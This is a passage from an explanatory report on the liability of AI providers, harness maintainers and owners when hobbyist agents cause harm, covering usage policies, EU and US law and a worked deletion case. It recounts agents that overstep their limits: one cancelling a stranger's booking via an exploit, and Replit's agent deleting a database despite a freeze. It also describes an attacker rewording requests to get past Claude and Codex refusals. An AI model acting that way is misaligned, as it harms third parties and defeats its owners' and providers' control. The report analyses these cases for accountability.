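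A company of OpenAI's size can also pay for damage. California wants it to give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky, although that money might not go to Hugging Face. OpenAI has helped Hugging Face investigate and given it access to models to improve its defences. A hobbyist whose agent did the same damage probably couldn't afford the repairs, and Hugging Face might not know who was responsible.

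## What providers' usage policies require and how they are enforced

A provider's usage policy contains the contract terms on what customers may do with its models. The provider can restrict or close the account of anyone who breaks those terms.

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026, replacing the version of 15 September 2025. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), OpenAI published a revision of its own policy on 21 October, and a new approval rule applies from 20 November.

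### Responsibility for what an agent does

Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, users are responsible for agents they "build or deploy", including what those agents do "through tools, browsers, or connected systems". This applies to an OpenClaw owner who uses Claude. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a German guide for product teams, that the owner can't escape blame by arguing that the agent acted on its own.

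Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since October 2025, already made subscribers responsible for all actions that Claude takes on their behalf. Separate commercial terms govern API keys, but the usage policy applies to both subscribers and API customers. Such terms may or may not also shift legal liability.

EconoTimes notes that OpenAI's policies also apply to developers who build its models into their own apps. OpenAI's new approval rule covers services that let other people use the models directly, so it applies to a small developer who gives customers direct access but not to a hobbyist with a private agent.

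### Prohibited acts, human review and disclosure

The three providers prohibit many of the same things. For example, Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (October 2025) and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (December 2024) all ban spam and fraud.

| | Anthropic (November 2026) | OpenAI (October 2025) | Google (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited acts | 15 categories, including unauthorised access to computers, harassment, fraud and disinformation | Deceit, fraud, scams, spam and impersonation, among others | Spam, phishing, malware and tracking people without consent, among others |
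| Human review | A qualified person must review advice and decisions about individuals in 11 areas | No automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review | No automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in high-risk areas without human supervision |
| Disclosure of AI | Required for consumer-facing agents and for high-risk advice or decisions | Separate rules for ChatGPT agent forbid concealing AI's role | No claiming that only a human made generated content, in order to deceive |

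The separate rules in the OpenAI column come from *Using Operator in line with our policies*, which covers OpenAI's own agent product.

Anthropic's 11 areas include medicine, credit, housing and employment. If a small landlord has an agent rank rental applications, someone with relevant training or experience and the authority to change the ranking must review it before the landlord acts on it. The landlord must also tell applicants that AI produced the ranking. Most jobs that hobbyists give their agents, such as sorting email and booking gym classes, fall outside these areas.

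The list also no longer includes automatically published content, which matters to amateurs. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the two versions and found that the earlier one treated such content as high-risk, which meant it required human review and disclosure. If an agent like MJ Rathbun uses Claude to publish a blog post that nobody has read, the lack of review no longer breaks that rule, but the post could still break the bans on harassment and on misleading information about a person.

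Under the disclosure rule, an agent that answers customers for a one-person business must tell them that they are dealing with AI, either at the start of each chat or in the interface. It is less clear whether the rule covers a private assistant that replies to its owner's friends, because such an assistant may not be "consumer-facing". Another rule bans fake personas that convince people they are talking to a human, so an owner who tells the agent to pose as a person would probably break it.

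### Control of physical equipment

The new version of Anthropic's usage policy adds rules for people who connect Claude to vehicles, drones, robot arms, heating equipment or other hardware that could hurt someone. The rules apply when the hardware acts on the model's output without a person's approval. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. Limits on speed, force, temperature and similar quantities must come from the equipment or a separate controller.

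If a hobbyist lets an OpenClaw agent fly a drone in a park, the policy would require a boundary in the drone's own flight controller and a person ready to take over, even if AGENTS.md says "stay inside the park". A smart lamp needs neither safeguard, because the policy exempts household devices that stay within the manufacturer's safety limits and can cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience.

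### Precautions that the policy leaves to the owner

Anthropic's policy does not require a sandbox, a log or a general approval step for an agent that works only with files, email and websites.

| Precaution | Does Anthropic's policy require it? |
|---|---|
| Sandbox or narrow permissions | No |
| Log of the agent's actions | No |
| Approval before tool calls | No, though a person must review high-risk advice and decisions |
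| A way to stop the agent | Only for hardware that could hurt someone |
| Limits enforced outside the model | Only for hardware that could hurt someone |

OpenClaw's default permissions let the agent run any command without approval. An owner who keeps these defaults still complies with the policy as long as the agent happens to do nothing prohibited.

Anthropic's guidance on agents mainly addresses deliberate misuse. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) says the company added the guidance because of the potential for large-scale abuse, malware and cyberattacks. The resulting help page, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, gives examples such as building phishing sites, manipulating polls and spamming crisis helplines. It gives no example of an agent that deletes its owner's inbox or of a gateway that anyone on the internet can reach. The accident in which Summer Yue's agent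 deleted some of her email would not obviously have broken any rule.

The consumer terms come somewhat closer to requiring care. Subscribers agree not to share their login details or API keys, and acknowledge that Claude's actions may not work as they intended. The terms also include an instruction not to rely on those actions without independently confirming their accuracy, but give no method for doing so.

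### An agent that breaks the policy unasked

Anthropic's current policy prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorisation. A Claude agent would break this rule if it exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system and cancelled a stranger's reservation, as Andrew Bird said his agent did in April under the earlier version of the policy. The policy exempts security research that the system owner has authorised or that falls within an official programme for reporting flaws, but telling the software company afterwards doesn't make the cancellation authorised. The agent's owner is responsible for what it does through its tools, so they would have broken the policy unintentionally even if they had asked only about the waiting list. Booking further ahead than the gym allows could also breach the policy, which bans getting around other services' terms.

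Intent may still affect the penalty. Under the policy, Anthropic can choose among several responses, starting with a warning, so it can treat an accident more leniently than a crime. But the policy doesn't specify which penalty applies to which violation, so an owner can't know in advance what to expect.

The same wording covers an agent that a hostile email has tricked into sending spam. Anthropic knows which account the agent used, even if no one can find the attacker. The rule gives owners a reason to be careful but doesn't explain how to comply. An owner without security training may not know how, and may discover a mistake only after the agent has harmed someone.

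A careful hobbyist might also reasonably be unsure whether Anthropic's policy allows them to test their own agent. The policy bans intentionally bypassing the guardrails in Anthropic's products without the company's authorisation, and gives "jailbreaking or prompt injection" as examples. An owner who sends hostile emails to their own agent to see whether it follows the instructions in them is doing something similar. The test is probably allowed if it concerns only the owner's own rules.

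### Detection, blocked outputs and bans

Anthropic's real-time safeguards can block an output, but a block does not by itself mean that the customer has broken the usage policy. The company's Safeguards Team also monitors use and can warn customers or slow, limit, suspend or end their access.

The September 2025 version allowed such measures if Anthropic learned of a violation. As Rijo notes, the new version requires only a suspicion, and its possible responses now include warnings and limits. The lower threshold should let the company stop harm sooner, but it should also lead to more mistakes. Those mistakes will be less serious if Anthropic uses the milder responses.

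Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. The total doesn't show how many of the accounts ran agents, how many bans were mistakes or how many offenders the company missed.

Automated enforcement can affect harmless projects. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an OpenClaw agent and trick it into revealing a secret. Willison (2026) reports that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, all of which failed, and that the volume of email led Google to suspend Irarrázaval's account. Although the suspension had nothing to do with a model, it shows that an owner can lose an account the agent needs because of messages other people send.

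Providers also can't tell from a request alone who sent it, and identity checks could help with this. Anthropic runs verification programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences, through which eligible customers can apply for adjusted safeguards. A hobbyist whose agent sorts email has no need to apply. Such checks are also less useful once somebody has stolen an account or key. *Signing in without actually signing in*, published by Okta, which sells login software, mentions a software architect who received an unexpected $25,000 bill. According to Okta, some AI providers now respond to signs of theft by logging the user out and removing the stored payment card.

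### The June 2026 intrusions

An inexperienced criminal unintentionally tested these safeguards by breaking into a server and using it to run Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex against other targets. OALABS Research first reported the case in *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published on 16 June 2026. The server's owner noticed the attacker, copied their working directory and gave it to the researchers. It contained more than 1,000 agent sessions and evidence of break-ins at at least 14 companies.

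In all those sessions, the researchers found nine policy blocks from Claude and one from Codex, or about one for every hundred sessions. The attacker presented the work as authorised security testing and reworded requests that were blocked. *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that most of the blocks came after he had stolen the data, when he asked how to make money from it. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) reports that the logs contain no evidence he earned anything and that an attempt to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency failed.

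The providers should have had an advantage, because the attacker used their own agent products, and in Claude Code at least, the provider can see complete sessions. However, he used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least a generation old, and newer models might have refused more. The logs also record only blocks that reached the attacker's machine, so they don't include anything the companies' account monitoring may have detected in the background.

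The attacker's Claude installation had belonged to a software developer who used it to design websites. Someone broke into the developer's server on 2 February and copied the whole installation two weeks later. If the attacker also used the developer's login, as seems likely, an identity check would have verified the developer, and a ban would have cut the developer off. The working directory held other stolen Claude installations, so closing one account might not have stopped the attacks. The best clue to the attacker's identity was in his conversations with Claude, where he had asked it to edit a CV with his full name on it.

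Stricter blocking could hinder legitimate security work. The OALABS researchers ran into several Claude policy blocks while building a tool to analyse the attacker's logs, and their editor opposes further restrictions on such work. Help Net Security adds that criminals could switch to older or less restrictive models, so broader refusals might hurt defenders more than criminals. Verification programmes partly solve this problem because customers can establish eligibility before starting work, so the model doesn't have to judge from the text alone whether they are authorised. But someone who steals a verified customer's login may also get the adjusted safeguards.

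Other evidence suggests that the June case was not unique. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on prompt logs that attackers left behind. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), which covers the same research, reports that hackers of all skill levels easily bypassed models' safeguards. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes individuals who used Claude to attack many victims; one of these attackers used stolen API keys. These cases can't be used to estimate how often enforcement succeeds, because attackers whom a provider stopped early would have left much less to study.

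Careless owners are harder to detect than this attacker was, because their requests contain no mentions of ransom or stolen data that might alert the provider.

### Claude subscriptions in outside harnesses

Anthropic's best-known action affecting amateur agents in 2026 was about payment. Its consumer terms already banned automated access to subscription services except through an API key or with the company's permission. A clarification about third-party agents took effect on 18 February, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users*. On 4 April, Anthropic stopped Pro and Max subscribers from using OpenClaw with the usage included in their plans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). It planned to extend the restriction to all other third-party harnesses within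 weeks.

Anthropic still allowed amateur agents, and owners could keep using Claude in OpenClaw by buying extra usage or supplying an API key. Anthropic gave subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's fee and offered discounts of up to 30% on usage bought in advance. The November usage policy has since banned services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which product is making them.

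The stated reason was load and cost. Anthropic's Boris Cherny said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". The Next Web estimated that running an agent for a full day costs $1,000 to $5,000 through the API, compared with $200 a month for the Max plan it cited. Those estimates may be too high, since the article lists Opus 4.6 at three times what Anthropic charged when the model was released in February. Even if they are, a month of the Reddit user's overnight loop would have cost about seven times the plan's monthly price at API rates.

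Critics suspected a competitive motive. Peter Steinberger, by then at OpenAI, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed harness and then locking out open source. Subscriptions still covered Claude Code, which gave users a financial reason to choose it over OpenClaw. Steinberger and the investor Dave Morin said they had tried to negotiate and won only a week's delay. The timing and the exception for Claude Code are consistent with a competitive motive, but also with a desire to reserve limited capacity for Anthropic's own products. Cherny openly gave priority to customers using Anthropic's products and API. Anthropic may have had both motives.

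Neither explanation has much to do with safety, and nobody has published a measurement of the restriction's effect on accidents. Paying for each token gives owners a stronger reason to set a spending cap and check for agents stuck in loops. The Next Web reported that some users faced costs 10 to 50 times higher. Such increases also give owners a reason to switch to cheaper models, which may be easier to fool with hostile text. Owners who disguised their harness as an approved product to keep the old price would have made their agents harder for Anthropic to recognise. The restriction did not change what an agent could do on its owner's computer, since anyone who switched to an API key on 4 April could run the same agent with the same permissions as before.

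## Who is liable in law

A usage policy is part of a contract, so it binds only the provider and the customers who accept it. The gym member whose place Bird's agent reportedly cancelled was not a party to Bird's agreement with Anthropic, and would have needed another legal basis to claim compensation.

The law deals with harm from agents in two ways. Regulation imposes duties before anything goes wrong, and a public authority can enforce them with orders or fines even if nobody has been hurt. Liability gives an injured person a right to compensation afterwards, though they may have to sue to get it. A company can owe compensation even if it complied with every regulation.

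### Contracts and injured strangers

According to Secure Agentics, a blog about agent security, model providers usually warn business customers that a model's output may be wrong or manipulated by outsiders, and leave them to judge whether it is fit for use. Customers also indemnify Anthropic, meaning they promise to cover its losses from claims that arise from their use of its outputs.

An injured stranger can still sue Anthropic even if a customer has agreed to indemnify the company. Anthropic can then try to recover the money from the customer, but that right is worth little if the customer is a hobbyist with no savings. Consumer-protection law may also limit what a company can demand from a private individual.

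The blog's main example is Replit's coding agent, which in July 2025 deleted a live database that Jason Lemkin was building with it, although he had ordered a freeze on changes. The database covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin was Replit's customer, so a contract governed much of what Replit owed him, but the people listed in the database had no such contract.

Secure Agentics argues that if a British firm had been in Lemkin's position, the UK's data-protection regulator would have pursued the firm rather than Replit, because the firm decided why and how to use the data. The regulator suggested in January 2026 that suppliers may eventually have to take on more of this responsibility.

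### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act doesn't itself give an injured person a right to compensation, though a breach of the Act might help them prove carelessness under national law. The European Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which gave companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk systems. According to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the amendments did not suspend or defer the duties of companies that supply general-purpose models.

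A general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT, can do many different tasks. Under the amended text on the European Commission's page *Article 53*, the provider of such a model must keep technical documentation about training and testing for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. It must also give anyone who intends to build the model into an AI system enough information about the model's capabilities and limitations to meet their own legal duties. *Annex XII*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the minimum contents of that information, starting with a general description of the model.

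This duty covers only the model. A provider can presumably meet much of it with public documentation, and the article does not require the provider to check which permissions an OpenClaw owner has granted.

Providers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", a category that almost certainly includes the leading commercial models. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it falls into this category. If it does, the provider must manage the model's risks, including those from its use in agents. The Commission described its views on agents as preliminary.

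The Act also regulates AI systems, and an agent is usually one because it combines a model with an interface. The Act uses "provider" for the makers of both models and systems, so "system builder" is a clearer name for someone who makes a system. Most system builders have no specific duties. When the Commission prepared the law, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

| Amateur build | Likely treatment under the AI Act |
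|---|---|
| A private agent that sorts its owner's email | No duties for the owner |
| An agent that chats with a one-person firm's customers | Customers must learn that they are dealing with AI |
| An agent that ranks a shop's job applicants | Probably high-risk, with duties on risk management, logs and human oversight once those rules apply |

The July amendments also treat labs' own systems differently from amateur-built ones. If the same company makes both the model and the system, the EU's AI Office is solely responsible for supervising the system, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Claude Code seems to meet that condition. A small developer's agent that uses Claude doesn't, so a national authority would normally supervise the agent, while the AI Office supervises the model inside it.

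### Personal use and open-source software

The AI Act exempts private individuals who use an AI system for a purely personal, non-professional activity (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The exemption covers an owner whose agent sorts family email but not a freelancer whose agent answers clients.

This exemption covers "deployers", the Act's word for people who use a system under their own authority, but not system builders. A system builder is anyone who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name, even for their own use. It is unclear whether a hobbyist who connects OpenClaw to Claude has developed a new system. For most private agents this makes no difference, because neither role brings any duties. It could matter if the agent writes to strangers, because the system builder is mainly responsible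 for making sure that people know they are dealing with AI.

OpenClaw's maintainers face a similar uncertainty. The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), another law firm's guide, calls this exception "surprisingly limited". A harness for agents that email people might fall under the transparency rules, so its licence may not exempt it. But OpenClaw comes without a model, and a regulator might decide that it isn't an AI system until an owner connects one.

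An owner can also turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose. If a shopkeeper sets up a general-purpose agent product to rank job applicants, the shopkeeper becomes the builder of a high-risk system under the European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the 2026 amendments. The original builder must then give the shopkeeper documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original builder clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in its terms might be enough.

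The shopkeeper would also need a written agreement with the suppliers of the system's parts, setting out what information and technical access they will provide. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, explains that this agreement is meant to let the builder of a high-risk system comply fully with the Act. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, so the shopkeeper would need an agreement with the model's provider but not with OpenClaw's maintainers. A shop with three employees would probably have to accept the provider's standard terms.

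### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's rules on compensation for defective products date from 1985. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces them for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. Courts may have trouble applying this date to an agent whose harness and model both change every few weeks.

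Under the Directive, a claimant has to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

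The Directive settles an old argument by making software a product, whether the buyer runs it on a device or reaches it over a network. Its introductory text, which the legal site Lexaris reproduces, says that software developers, including builders of AI systems, count as manufacturers. A model served through an API fits this description fairly well because it is software. A provider could object that the text mentions AI systems, while the AI Act treats a model as only one part of a system, but this objection seems weak because the text covers software developers in general.

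Makers of components can be liable too. If a company builds a defective model into a robot that it sells, an injured person can claim against both the robot's manufacturer and the model's provider. This rule is harder to apply to an amateur build because the hobbyist who combined the parts never sold anything. A claimant would probably do better to treat the model as a product rather than a component.

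Free and open-source software is outside the Directive if its developers supply it non-commercially. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* (2024) from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. A volunteer who publishes a harness for nothing therefore can't face a claim under the Directive, but a company that sells a packaged version can. OpenClaw falls between these cases because a foundation runs it and some of its maintainers work for companies, though their employment alone probably doesn't make the software commercial.

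Under the Directive, information such as media files and e-books isn't a product either, so it is unclear whether every skill counts as one. A skill that contains a script is at least partly software. One that contains only written advice looks more like a page from a manual, although the model may act on it without anybody reading it first.

The Directive also allows only natural persons, not companies, to recover compensation. They can claim for death or injury, and for damage to property unless they used it exclusively for professional purposes. They can also claim for destroyed or corrupted data, such as family photographs, but only if they did not use the data professionally. A self-employed plumber who loses a customer list has to rely on national law instead.

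### Negligence and product liability in the United States

American law on this subject is tort law, made mostly by state courts. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can award damages. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) concludes that negligence is the only tort that clearly applies to AI developers currently.

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused a type of harm the law compensates. Ramakrishnan thinks this flexible test suits general-purpose models because a court can apply it to almost any careless decision. For example, it can cover a lab's failure to protect a model from theft, even though the lab never sold the model to the thief.

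Product liability is less certain. Some forms of it let an injured person win without proving carelessness. But according to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. The answer may differ between states.

Negligence law also gives no compensation for purely financial loss or emotional injury, except in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a consumer because its developer was negligent. If a human employee had done this, the victim could claim for fraud, but under existing negligence law the developer owes the victim no duty. Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black hole" and proposes that courts borrow from other areas of law to create such a duty. Developers would have to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person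 did them.

A claimant may also struggle to prove what a developer did wrong, since the developer holds the evidence. Ramakrishnan suggests that a clear malfunction by the model should be enough on its own for the case to reach a jury. In a stronger version of the proposal, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Courts have accepted similar reasoning for other accidents, but a claimant can't yet count on either version.

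Causation is another problem if several people contributed to the harm. The claimant first has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. The court then decides whether the harm was foreseeable enough to hold the defendant responsible. If another person acted between the carelessness and the harm, the decision usually depends on whether someone in the defendant's position could have expected that act.

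Suppose a provider carelessly releases a model that tends to delete files without permission, and an owner runs it with no approval step. The provider may still be liable despite the owner's carelessness, because thousands of owners do the same and the provider could have foreseen it. The provider would have a better defence if the owner had rewritten the harness to remove every safeguard. A third person's deliberate crime is more likely than carelessness to break the causal link between the provider and the harm, unless the crime was foreseeable.

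Ramakrishnan also mentions liability for carelessly entrusting a dangerous model to someone, even if the model has no defect. A familiar comparison is lending a car to an obviously drunk driver. This argument would be stronger against a provider that had seen an account misuse its model repeatedly than against one that had sold an API key to an unknown hobbyist.

Courts have had few chances to apply these rules to AI. The first group of suits that Ramakrishnan lists mostly concerns harm from chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida refused in 2025 to dismiss claims against the maker of a chatbot. The parties agreed to settle that case and four related ones in January 2026, before trial. *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, filed in December 2025, is closer to a claim by an injured stranger. It alleges facts similar to Ramakrishnan's example of a chatbot that confirms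 a psychotic user's belief that his mother is plotting against him. He then kills his mother, who never used the chatbot.

California's November suit against OpenAI concerns agents, but the state brought it over a lab's own tests, so even a ruling for the state might not settle what a provider owes someone whose files a hobbyist's agent has deleted.

### AB 316 and the federal proposals

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, removed one defence for everyone from the provider to the owner. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.Law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

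The law does not make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or try to show that someone else was at fault. The claimant must still prove their case under existing rules, including the general duty of ordinary care described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*. Labour unions supported the bill, while the technology industry group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

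Congress could override some state rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill, covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Ordinary negligence law would probably survive because it applies to everyone and doesn't target AI. The draft's effect on AB 316 is harder to predict because that law covers users as well as developers.

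In September, senators were negotiating another draft that would also override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. A federal duty of care could help injured people if it let them sue, or leave them worse off if only the government could enforce it and it displaced state claims. An earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would let injured people sue AI developers under rules based on product liability. Unless Congress enacted one of these three proposals, a claimant would have to rely on state law.

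### When an agent deletes a stranger's business records

Suppose a self-employed caterer shares an online folder with a hobbyist who is choosing a menu for a party. The folder also contains invoices and an order book, and the caterer mistakenly gives the hobbyist full editing rights. Months later, the hobbyist asks an OpenClaw agent to free up storage space. A skill for tidying online storage instructs the model to delete any files the hobbyist has never opened. The provider's model requests the deletion, and the harness carries it out without requiring confirmation, because the hobbyist has kept the default settings. The caterer has no backup, spends 6,000 dollars or euros rebuilding the records and loses another 4,000 in missed orders.

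We assume all the software came out after 9 December 2026, so the new Directive applies in Europe. The American version of the case takes place in California.

In California, the caterer's most direct claim against the owner is for negligence. The caterer would have to prove that a reasonable person would not have let an agent delete shared files without approval, and that doing so caused the loss. Under AB 316, the owner couldn't use the agent's autonomy as a defense, but could argue that the deletion was unforeseeable, or that the caterer was partly to blame for sharing the folder carelessly and keeping no backup. If a jury put 30% of the blame on the caterer, an award of $10,000 would fall to $7,000.

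The claim could still fail because of the type of loss. If the court treats the deletion as damage to property, the caterer can probably recover the cost of rebuilding the records and perhaps some of the lost orders. If the court sees only a financial loss, the caterer may recover nothing in negligence. Courts have been inconsistent about whether electronic files count as property, so the caterer's lawyer would argue hard that they do and that the deletion damaged them.

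In Europe, the caterer can't rely on the Directive because the owner never supplied a product commercially and the data were used for professional purposes. The caterer would need to prove fault under national law, and the result could depend on the country. French law has a broad rule that people must repair damage they cause through fault. German law generally protects specific rights, such as property, so the caterer would again have to argue that a deleted file counts as property.

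**The harness maintainers.** An American court would first have to decide whether OpenClaw's maintainers owed the caterer any duty of care. If they did, the caterer would have to prove that it was unreasonable to let a new agent run every command without approval. The maintainers would point to their documentation, which explains the risk and offers stricter settings. That defense is stronger against the owner than against the caterer, who had no reason to read the documentation. Blaming the owner's intervening conduct wouldn't help them much either, since it is highly foreseeable that an owner will keep a program's default settings.

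The open-source licence is unlikely to defeat the claim by itself. Such licences usually disclaim liability, but the caterer never accepted one. The rule on financial loss is a more serious obstacle, and the caterer would also have to work out which of the code's many contributors to sue. In Europe, the maintainers could rely on the exception for non-commercial open-source software. Even if a court found the project commercial, the Directive would not cover the caterer's professional data.

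**The skill author.** The instruction to delete unopened files was careless, since a shared folder can easily contain files that matter to someone else. To win in California, the caterer would have to show that the author owed a duty to people whose files the skill might reach and that the instruction caused the deletion. Proving causation requires a record of the text the model received. Without it, the author could argue that the model would have deleted the files anyway.

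If the author had written the skill to destroy strangers' files, the caterer could claim for an intentional wrong, and the gap in negligence law would matter less. But people who write malicious skills rarely use their real names. The other defendants could also argue that the author's crime had broken the chain of causation. The maintainers would find this harder to argue after researchers had reported hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub.

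In Europe, someone who writes a free skill might benefit from the open-source exception or argue that a page of written advice is only information. They would need neither argument against this caterer, because the Directive does not cover professional data.

The provider is the defendant most likely to have enough money to pay damages, but the case against it is harder to prove. In California, the caterer would have to show that the provider failed to take reasonable care in training, testing or releasing the model, and that reasonable care would have prevented the deletion. The provider's test results might show that it knew the model tended to take destructive actions without asking. Anthropic had published a warning about this kind of behavior in Opus 4.6. Such a warning is evidence that the provider knew of the risk, but also that it told its customers.

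The provider would argue that the model followed its instructions, and that the owner had installed the skill and permitted deletions. This makes the caterer's case weaker than the gym member's, in which, by Bird's account, nobody had asked for the cancellation. Ramakrishnan's proposal to let a clear malfunction reach the jury would also help the gym member more, because a court may not consider following a bad skill a malfunction.

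A European claim under the Directive would require proof that the model was defective, which the same facts make doubtful. It would fail anyway because the data was professional. The caterer could try a fault-based claim under national law. If the provider had known about the model's tendency and left it out of the information the AI Act requires, the omission might be evidence of fault. The caterer would still have to show that the owner would have read the information and acted differently.

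If the provider had to pay, it might try to recover the money from the owner under the indemnity in its terms. The owner could then pay for the loss even though the caterer had sued only the provider.

The result would change if the contents of the folder or the consequences of the deletion were different. This table assumes that the claimant has proved everything else.

| Loss | EU Product Liability Directive | US negligence law |
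|---|---|---|
| Business records | Excluded | Uncertain; depends on whether the court treats files as property |
| Missed orders | Excluded | Usually excluded unless they follow from damage to property |
| The caterer's family photographs | Covered | Uncertain, and their market value may be very low |
| Distress | Only medically recognised psychological harm | Only in narrow circumstances |
| Physical injury | Covered | Covered |

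If the folder contained family photographs, the caterer could claim against the provider under the Directive, but would still have to prove that the model was defective. The compensation might also be small, because a court would have to value pictures that nobody else would buy.

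## The case for and against holding providers responsible

Under current law, the caterer might recover nothing from the provider. Whether the provider should owe the caterer anything is a separate question, and people who argue about it often mean different things by "responsible".

### Four senses of responsibility

*Hart on Responsibility* discusses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's story about a drunken sea captain, which illustrates the many meanings of "responsible". The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job. He was responsible for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it, though he claimed the storms were responsible. A court then held him responsible for the deaths. Hart distinguished responsibility based on role, cause, liability and capacity (the ability to understand and control one's own conduct). A slightly different division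 is more useful for amateur-built agents.

| Sense | Question | The gym case, by Bird's account |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Whose acts or omissions contributed to the harm? | Bird's request, the model's output, the harness that sent it and the gym's missing check |
| Duty | Who should have taken steps to prevent it? | Possibly Bird, Anthropic, OpenClaw's maintainers and the gym's software company |
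| Blame | Who could have known better and acted differently? | Depends on what each of them knew in April |
| Payment | Who should bear the cost? | Whoever the law or a fair rule selects, which may be someone who did nothing wrong |

Much of the dispute comes from switching between these senses. People who say "Claude cancelled the booking, so Anthropic should pay" have identified a cause but haven't shown that Anthropic neglected a duty. Others say "Bird gave the agent his login, so Anthropic isn't responsible", but Bird's duty doesn't remove anyone else's, just as a driver's duty to brake for a pedestrian doesn't remove the manufacturer's duty to supply working brakes.

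Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault when Ash wiped its email setup. Their candidates are the non-owner who requested it, the agent itself, its owner, the framework's developers and the model's provider. They leave the question open, noting that psychology, philosophy and law may answer it differently. Several of these parties could have prevented the loss, so more than one can be at fault. The agent is the least useful to hold responsible, because it has no money and punishing it would achieve nothing.

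Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that some arrangements of people and software make accountability impossible, however hard anyone tries. They looked for 20 conditions that produce this result and found 17 of them in OpenClaw. In the matplotlib case, the agent was the only visible actor for more than a week, and about a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took its side. The paper's diagnosis rests on three public sources. Nguyen and colleagues accept that accountability could become possible if the arrangement changed, and a new duty for providers would be one such change.

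### The argument in five premises

The case for provider duties runs roughly as follows:

1. The provider's model selects the harmful step.
2. The provider can foresee that kind of harm.
3. The provider can reduce the harm at a reasonable cost.
4. Many owners can neither judge the risk nor compensate victims.
5. The provider profits from the use.

Supporters conclude that the provider should take reasonable precautions and bear some of the cost when those precautions fail. The premises about selection, foresight and cost mainly support a duty to prevent harm. The premises about owners' limits and the provider's profit mainly support a duty to help pay for it. Even if all five premises are true, it doesn't follow that a provider deserves blame for a particular accident.

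### The model's part in the harm

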